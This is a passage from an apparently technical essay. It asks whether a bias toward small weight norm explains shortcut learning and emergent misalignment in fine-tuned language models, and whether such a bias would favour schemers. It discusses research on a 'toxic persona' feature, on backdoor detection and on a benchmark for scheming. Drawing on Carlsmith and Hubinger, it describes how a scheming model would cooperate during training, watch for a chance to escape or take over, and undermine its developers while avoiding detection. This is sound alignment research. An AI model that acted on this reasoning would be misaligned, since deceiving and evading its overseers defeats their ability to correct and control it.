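They also find a cause of shortcut reliance unrelated to minimum norm. They built a training set with equal numbers of images that followed and broke the shortcut, then duplicated the first kind until it outnumbered the second ten to one. Duplicates add no new constraints, so the minimum-norm solution stays the same. Yet networks trained on the duplicated set relied more on the shortcut. Early gradients reflect how often the shortcut works, and training takes extremely long to undo their effect. A model's reliance on a shortcut therefore doesn't show a bias toward small norm.

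Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) vary the strength of the shortcut directly in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. In their linear task, a stable feature always equals the label, and a shortcut that matches the label 90% of the time is multiplied by B, which plays the role of s in the toy model. With B = 10, producing a given score through the shortcut requires a hundredth as much squared norm as producing it through the stable feature. They prove that if exceptions are rare enough, B is large enough and there are enough noise inputs for memorising, more of the largest-margin classifier's score comes from the shortcut than from the stable feature. This can happen even with fewer weights than training examples.

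Their experiment used 1,000 training examples, about 100 of them exceptions, and 298 noise inputs. The trained model classified all the training examples correctly, but its accuracy was below 40% when they reversed the correlation. Specifying the exceptions would take about 460 bits, so the stable feature clearly gives the shorter description.

The experiment supports the norm explanation less strongly than the theorem does. With about three noise inputs per exception, memorising the exceptions takes considerable norm. The optimality conditions imply that, in the exact largest-margin classifier for data like these, the shortcut would contribute at most about half as much to the score as the stable feature. But the trained model got only about 30% of new exceptions right, so it relied more on the shortcut than on the stable feature. It was therefore still far from the largest-margin solution,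 although its training loss was about 10⁻⁹. The slow unlearning that Nagarajan and colleagues describe better explains this run. A factor of 10 in the input also makes the gradient for the shortcut's weight ten times larger, so training learns the shortcut first.

Puli and colleagues then replaced the usual loss with losses that rise again once an example's margin passes a target, which pushes all margins towards the same value. This reduced reliance on shortcuts in several image and language tasks. These losses change both the solution that training approaches and the route it takes, so either explanation could account for the improvement.

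### Why narrow fine-tuning changes behaviour elsewhere

Language models show a similar effect on a larger scale. Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. This is called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced it and also produced it by training on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. They produced it in a reasoning model too, by using reinforcement learning to reward bad answers.

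They looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's activations into many features. Out of 2.1 million features, one they call the "toxic persona" had the strongest effect. In text like that used for pretraining, it responds mainly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o's activations produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from those of fine-tuned models suppressed such answers. They suggest that pretraining creates such personas and that fine-tuning amplifies them because this makes the bad training answers more likely. The change spreads to other behaviour because the persona affects that too.

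This is reuse of an existing feature, as in the toy model, but the evidence comes from activations and does not show that using the persona added little norm. The training data never required the condition "only when writing code", and leaving it out reduces both description length and norm. Wang and colleagues take the reinforcement-learning result to suggest that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", since a reward carries much less information than a worked example. That argument is closer to one about description length than one about norm.

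*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tested whether broad misalignment needs features the model already has. Before fine-tuning a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from Alibaba, Nadaf compared its activations on identical text when the prompt described the speaker as reckless and when it described the speaker as careful. The differences in four unrelated subject areas shared a small set of directions. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% of answers to zero, while removing random directions made no difference.

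But the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour it was trained on. If a narrow solution existed at a somewhat higher norm, we might have expected training to find it once the lower-norm solution was blocked. Either the narrow solution required too large a norm or the narrow task also needed the removed directions, and the experiment does not show which.

Other results also point to the model's existing representations. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's activations on a question before fine-tuning to partly predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards. The predictions explained between 22% and 52% of the variation, according to their conference slides. The more the activations on training and test questions overlapped, the more similarly fine-tuning changed them. Overlap could reduce the norm needed for spreading, but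 it would also cause spreading without any preference for small norm, because a gradient step that changes one activation pattern also changes similar ones.

The size of the effect is uncertain. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) finds that it is sensitive to minor properties of the training data, and attributes an apparently instant recovery from misalignment largely to response length. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, a forum post about a student project, notes that the usual tests also count answers as misaligned when they merely drift into the training topic, such as by giving financial advice in reply to an open question. *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) reports misalignment in 4.5% to 5.9% of coherent answers after training on harmless data about unusual tastes, so a malicious persona may not always be involved. *Not All Misalignment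 Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) compares eight models and 13 datasets and finds that models with similar overall rates of misalignment can misbehave in very different ways.

### A direct test of norm

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, tested the size of the weight change directly by fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on insecure code, either changing all the weights or using low-rank adapters. The model gave broadly misaligned answers 10.4% of the time with rank-1 adapters, 1.3% of the time with rank-64 adapters, and almost never after full fine-tuning. They suggest that an adapter of very low rank has too little freedom to form a dedicated circuit for insecure code, so reusing the misalignment persona is "a cheaper solution".

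Limiting the rank of a weight change shortens its description but does not limit how far the weights can move, so a change with a short description can still have a large norm. The pattern is also not general. Adapters on 7- and 14-billion-parameter models showed no such peak at low rank, and full fine-tuning on bad medical advice made about 22% of the larger model's answers broadly misaligned.

To test norm separately, they repeated full fine-tuning on insecure code with a penalty of

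λ × ‖θ − θ₀‖²,

where θ₀ stands for the weights before fine-tuning and θ for the current ones. If the persona were the solution that needs the smallest change, a stronger penalty should make training rely on it more.

| λ | Broadly misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12% |
| 0.0001 | 0.75% |
| 0.001 | 0.62% |
| 0.01 | 1.12% |

Drake and Eberstadt conclude that limiting the size of the update does not bring out the persona. The rate rises slightly, from 1 in 800 answers to 9 in 800, but a control model trained on good medical advice also reached about 1%.

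This is weak evidence against the simple prediction. The test used one random seed and one dataset. The share of insecure code also fell from 9.9% with no penalty to zero with the strongest penalty, so at that setting the model no longer showed the narrow behaviour. A penalty can only affect whether the solution is narrow or broad if the model still learns the task. Full fine-tuning had also produced almost no broad misalignment in this case, so the test could not show whether a penalty would preserve or reduce the much larger effect of bad medical advice.

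## Would a preference for small norm favour schemers?

The simplicity argument for expecting schemers starts from the wide range of goals that could motivate scheming. In full, Carlsmith's version has three premises:

1. The simplest goal that leads to scheming is simpler than any goal that leads to equally good performance without scheming.
2. A simpler goal takes up fewer of the network's parameters.
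3. Training favours networks that need fewer parameters for the same job.

An earlier version of this argument appears in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022), the transcript of a talk. Hubinger divides a model into a picture of the world, a procedure for achieving goals, and a goal. Every capable model needs roughly the same picture and procedure, so only the goal's complexity differs. A model whose goal is what its developers want has to specify that whole goal in its weights, and the specification grows as their wishes become more complicated. A schemer's goal can be as short as "gold coins", because the schemer works out what the developers want while it runs.

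### How much simpler could the goal be?

Carlsmith accepts that schemers can probably have simpler goals, but thinks the advantage is small. He mostly uses parameter simplicity because it requires no choice of programming language and because parameters are a resource that training certainly has to allocate.

His first estimate is of how many parameters a model needs to store a concept. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them for concepts as complex as honesty, and represents at least 10,000 such concepts. Each concept then takes at most about a million parameters, or a millionth of the model. But a schemer also needs the concept of honesty, because it has to predict what its trainers will reward, so it can save only the parameters that would turn the concept into a goal.

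Carlsmith pictures this step as adding a pointer to an entry in a database of concepts. With 2⁵⁰ concepts, an efficient code needs at most 50 bits for an average pointer. If each bit takes one parameter, a schemer with the shortest possible pointer saves at most about 50 parameters, one twenty-billionth of the model. He also sees no clear reason why pointers to complicated concepts should be longer than pointers to simple ones.

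Whether 50 parameters are negligible depends on why training would favour simplicity. In what Carlsmith calls the "contributors to reward" frame, training selects only for reward, and a simple goal helps by leaving more parameters for the task. Fifty spare parameters in a trillion would make no noticeable difference. In the "extra criteria" frame, training selects for simplicity as well as reward, so simplicity can decide between models that earn the same reward. If this preference followed Solomonoff's prior, in which each extra bit halves a hypothesis's probability, it would favour a goal 50 bits shorter by about 10¹⁵ to 1, however large the rest of the model was. Carlsmith's fractions therefore imply a small advantage only in the first frame.

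Even odds like these might not last. Discussing a related argument, Carlsmith suggests that one step of gradient descent may halve the set of candidate goals, in which case 50 steps could offset 50 bits. But gradient descent would take those steps only if the other model earned more reward or did better on some other criterion.

### The premises in terms of norm

A preference for small norm belongs in the second frame. An L2 penalty adds up the squares of the weights, so a large weight in one place does not increase the penalty on weights elsewhere, and a goal with a small norm frees no capacity for other tasks. Normalisation layers are a partial exception, because a strong signal for one goal leaves a smaller share of their output for everything else.

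The second premise fails when simplicity is measured by weight norm instead of parameters. In Carlsmith's database, "pleasure" might be at location 15 and "wabi-sabi", a Japanese ideal of imperfect beauty, at location 125,355. Writing these locations takes 4 and 17 bits. But the reuse calculation in the previous section shows that the norm needed to act on a feature depends on how strongly the feature is active. If "wabi-sabi" had an activation of 2 and "pleasure" one of 0.5, the "wabi-sabi" goal would need a sixteenth of the squared norm that the "pleasure" goal needs, despite its longer address.

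The first premise relies on the variety of scheming goals. If the norms of all goals were drawn at random from the same range, and 1,000 scheming goals competed with one other goal, the goal with the lowest norm would be a scheming one 99.9% of the time. But the ranges may differ. Suppose features that matter for the training tasks have activations around 2, while all others stay below 1. Then no goal unrelated to the tasks would need less norm than a goal tied to them, however many unrelated goals there were. Carlsmith makes a similar point about simplicity in general, that if prominence in training makes a goal simpler to pursue, this helps the intended goal and the goal of getting reward as well as the schemer's goal. On the other hand, pretraining might have produced strong features for money, status or survival, which would reduce the norm a scheming goal needs.

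A preference for small norm also changes which goals a schemer would probably have. Carlsmith objects that a strong preference for simple goals, regardless of how training reached them, might produce models that want to "maximize hydrogen" even if training focused entirely on gold coins, a prediction he doubts. A preference for small norm need not predict this, because a feature that training never uses is unlikely to be among the strongest. Long-term versions of goals from training, such as acquiring gold forever, would be a more natural result. The norm version of the argument therefore makes more believable predictions, but it gives up much of the free choice of goals that the original argument relies on.

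The third premise becomes the claim that training favours small norm. This is more plausible for pretraining than for reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, weight decay has too little time to matter, and any relevant preference is more likely to be for small changes to the pretrained model.

### Four goals for the same assistant

Carlsmith compares four kinds of goal that could all earn high reward. The table applies his comparison to a chat assistant whose developers reward it according to graders' scores, and lists what training would have to add to a pretrained model.

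| Goal | Features to connect to behaviour | Other additions |
|---|---|---|
| Intended goal: help users honestly and safely | Helpfulness, honesty, harm | Weights that settle conflicts between these, and corrections where graders reward something else |
| Proxy: please the user | Whether the user seems pleased | Corrections where pleasing the user earns a low score |
| Reward: get a high score for this answer | What the grader will score highly | A restriction to the current task, and perhaps a more precise model of the grader |
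| Long-term goal pursued by scheming: for example, acquire money | Money, and its value in the distant future | Reasoning from the goal to good behaviour in training, predictions of the score, and a way to recognise when to stop cooperating |

The intended goal has the longest description of the four, but it may not need the largest norm. If all three of its features are active at strength 2 in every example, the model can reach a score of 4 by weighting them equally, with a squared norm of 1.33, compared with 4 for a single feature. If only one of the three is active in each example, the model needs a weight of 2 on each feature, and the squared norm is 12.

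A network can represent the proxy with a small norm as long as exceptions are rare and easy to memorise. Varied training can remove this advantage. One comment on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) cites an experiment by Langosco and colleagues in which a game-playing agent had to collect a coin that always lay at the right-hand edge of the level. The agent learned to go right instead of seeking the coin. Putting the coin in random places in a couple of per cent of training episodes corrected this. So few episodes may have been enough because randomly placed coins are hard to memorise one by one.

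Reward needs no corrections, because it agrees with the training signal by definition, but Hubinger doubts that it is a simple goal. "Reward" could mean the output of a formula, a number in a computer's memory or a person's approval, and the model would have to represent one of these using concepts it already has. This would require only a small norm if pretraining had left a strong feature for "this would get a high mark".

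The schemer needs that feature too, since it can earn a high score only by predicting what earns one. Unlike a model that seeks reward, it doesn't need a direct connection from predicted score to behaviour, but it does need a connection to the long-term goal, plus whatever reasoning leads from that goal to a high score. Which model has the smaller norm therefore depends mostly on how much of that reasoning would have to be added in training.

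### The case that the reasoning is nearly free

Hubinger argues that training has to add very little to a capable model to make it a schemer. Such a model already works out which actions serve a goal, because ordinary tasks require it. If training extends one of its proxies into the distant future, the model can use the same reasoning to conclude that it should cooperate for now. This takes extra computation each time the model runs, but Hubinger holds that it does not make the weights more complex, because the conclusion exists only in the activations.

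The L2 norm supports this argument because it counts shared weights only once. Suppose the model's general planning circuit has a squared norm of 10,000 and the model needs it for ordinary tasks. Connecting a new goal to that circuit through a single weight of 2 adds 4 to the squared norm, while the circuit contributes the same 10,000 whichever goal the model has.

The model may also have learned the required argument already. Carlsmith notes that GPT-4 could explain deceptive alignment, Hubinger's term for scheming, when he asked about it. A model trained on such explanations does not have to discover that cooperating can protect a goal.

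### The case that it is a lasting cost

Carlsmith thinks the disadvantage of a schemer's extra reasoning probably outweighs the advantage of its simpler goal. He divides this reasoning into deciding to do well in training, checking whether the time has come to escape or take over, and, optionally, undermining the developers before then. Deciding to do well may be easy for a capable model. Checking for the right time is harder if developers monitor the model closely and set traps that look like opportunities. Undermining the developers is harder still, because the model has to avoid getting caught.

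Carlsmith tries to quantify the first kind. Suppose a network can perform up to 10,000 steps in sequence for each input, and deciding to cooperate takes ten steps in which it does no work on the task. Scheming then uses 0.1% of its computation. Based on his estimate for a concept like honesty, the simpler goal saves at most 0.0001% of its parameters. He would be surprised if the smaller percentage mattered more, though he calls the calculation "very initial and hazy". Both effects could be too small to matter compared with details such as when developers stop training.

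Most of this extra computation would not increase the norm because, as in looped networks, the same weights can be run for longer. A preference for small norm therefore penalises schemers less than a preference for speed does. Hubinger also doubts that a preference for speed can protect against scheming, because the smallest networks that fit their training data tend to generalise worst.

But reusing weights is not always possible. In an ordinary transformer, each token passes through every layer once. If the planning circuit sits in the middle layers and has to run twice, first to decide whether to cooperate and then to plan the task, the network needs a second copy in later layers. In the example above, that copy could increase the squared norm by up to another 10,000. A model that writes out its reasoning avoids this, because the same layers process each new token and can use the earlier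 conclusion. A model could also store the conclusion "do well in training" in its weights. Carlsmith points out that a stored conclusion takes up parameters, as a goal does, and that training might then keep the conclusion and discard the goal that led to it.

If no chance to defect arises in training, weights dedicated to recognising one never raise the reward, and they lower it whenever they respond by mistake. With no gradient to maintain them, weight decay could remove them over a long pretraining run, but could hardly do so in a short reinforcement-learning run. Ordinary tasks would still maintain a general planner, which could also recognise a chance to defect.

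### Would a schemer keep its goal?

In Hubinger's account, a schemer's goal stops changing once it leads to full cooperation. Any other long-term goal would produce the same behaviour, so replacing the goal would not increase the reward. He makes an exception for "regularization updates", which include weight decay.

In this situation, weights can drift between solutions that fit equally well. Suppose two long-term goals feed into the same planner and both recommend cooperation. Weight decay would gradually shift the model towards the goal with the stronger feature, without changing its behaviour in training. The drift might also lead to a model that is not a schemer. If the model reasons from "acquire money" to "get a high score" to good behaviour, making the high score its final goal would remove the need for the weights that connect the score to money.

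One reply is that the schemer's weights may contain no goal of getting a high score. The model may instead infer from its money goal, each time it runs, that it should score highly, so removing the money goal would leave nothing to drive the behaviour. Training would first have to build a direct connection from predicted score to behaviour, which would also add to the norm. A preference for small norm would lead away from scheming only if that connection added less to the norm than the money goal does, and if the weights could make the change without a temporary loss of reward.

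The possibility of drift also weakens the motive for scheming. Carlsmith observes that a model has less reason to cooperate with training for the sake of its current goal if it expects training to replace that goal with a simpler one. But drift is slow, so a schemer that formed during a short reinforcement-learning run could keep its goal.

### Does training find short descriptions at all?

The argument so far depends on training preferring simplicity of some kind. Some researchers think that training favours functions with short descriptions because many settings of the weights compute them. Hubinger cites work by Mingard and colleagues, who compared gradient descent with drawing weights at random and keeping only those that fit the data. The two methods had fairly similar probabilities of producing a given function. Carlsmith cites further experiments in which random weights computed simple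 functions more often than complex ones, where simplicity was measured by how well a standard compression method worked.

Mingard also appeals to a theorem called the Levin bound. As Carlsmith states it, the probability of drawing a function f at random is at most 2^(−K(f)), up to a constant factor. Carlsmith suspects that the bound is not very informative, because it seems to hold for any way of drawing the weights. It is also only an upper limit, so it does not guarantee that simple functions are common.

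A single square matrix of weights shows that most weight settings can compute functions that lack short descriptions. If the matrix is the whole model, and different matrices compute different functions, a randomly drawn matrix almost certainly has no description much shorter than the list of its entries. Matrices of low rank have shorter descriptions, but the chance of drawing one exactly is zero. Those who expect short descriptions can answer that this example distinguishes functions too finely. If we group functions that behave almost alike, the simpler groups may still contain more weight settings.

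Favouring functions that many weight settings compute is also different from favouring small norm. A million weights drawn from a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.02 almost always have a norm within 0.1 of 20. Random draws therefore hardly differ in norm, so we can infer little from the random-sampling evidence about what weight decay would select.

The difference affects the counting argument, which starts from the claim that far more goals lead to scheming than to good performance without it. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) shows that this style of argument is still in use. In a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay, Steven Byrnes treats counting and simplicity as two ways of describing the same thing. A short specification leaves many bits free, and each way of setting them gives another model. This link between counting and simplicity does not hold for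 a minimum-norm solution, which sets free weights to zero. Under a preference for small norm, the scheming goal that needs the smallest norm competes with the alternative that needs the smallest norm. Having more goals of either kind matters only if it lowers the smallest norm for that kind.

Belrose and Pope reject the simplicity argument altogether. They say that if "simple" means "short in an efficient code", it is just another word for "likely", and intuitions about simple goals cannot establish what is likely. If "simple" refers to what training actually favours, they think the evidence is against scheming. They describe deep networks as behaving like collections of shallower ones, which would struggle with long chains of reasoning. They also cite a bias towards functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change slightly, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour sharply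 in response to subtle signs that it can escape.

The second point agrees with what norm measures, since a steep spike needs far more norm than a gentle slope. But the relevant steepness is relative to the model's own features. If the model already had a strong feature for "nobody is watching", a small weight on that feature could change its behaviour completely. A preference for small norm counts against sudden betrayal only if the model's internal signals of an opportunity are also weak.

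Belrose and Pope also parody the simplicity argument. A network that overfits could return a constant on every new input, which is simpler than generalising, so by the same logic training should produce overfitting. As an argument about description length, this leaves out the bits needed to memorise the training data. Their own example of four-digit addition has 992 training problems and 19,999 possible sums, so storing the answers alone takes about 14,000 bits, far more than a short program for addition. The parody does succeed against versions of the simplicity argument that measure only part of the model, such as those that compare goals but ignore the schemer's extra reasoning.

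In a comment under *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Carlsmith points out that counting and simplicity arguments both ignore the path that training takes, while other arguments in his report do not. Hubinger sees evidence on both sides of whether the path matters. Networks that grok reach exactly the same algorithm after very different early phases, whereas copies of a language model fine-tuned on identical data sometimes generalise in completely different ways. If the path matters this much, a lower norm may not help a goal that training never comes near.

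### No measurement of a scheming goal's norm

No published study seems to have measured how much norm a scheming goal needs, either in absolute terms or compared with the other three goals. *SchemeArena* (2026) tests scheming through behaviour. It varies whether an agent has a long-term goal, how much pressure it is under, how specific a hint it gets and how closely someone monitors it. Such tests can show when a model schemes, but not how much norm its goal needs, because two models with the same behaviour can have very different norms.

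The closest work on weights is *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (2026), which examines whether the shape of a fine-tuned adapter's weights reveals its training objective and predicts harmful behaviour. It cites Zhong and Raghunathan, who detected hidden backdoors from changes in a model's weights. An objective can leave a recognisable pattern whether it needs a large norm or a small one, so detecting the pattern does not show how large a norm the objective needs.

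Measuring how much a goal adds to the norm would also require finding the weights that carry the goal. Belrose and Pope doubt that networks keep goals in a separate place. They think a model learns many habits that depend on context, and that people use goals to summarise the resulting behaviour. If they are right, a goal's norm would have no definite value, though one could still compare the norms of whole networks that scheme with those of networks that do not.
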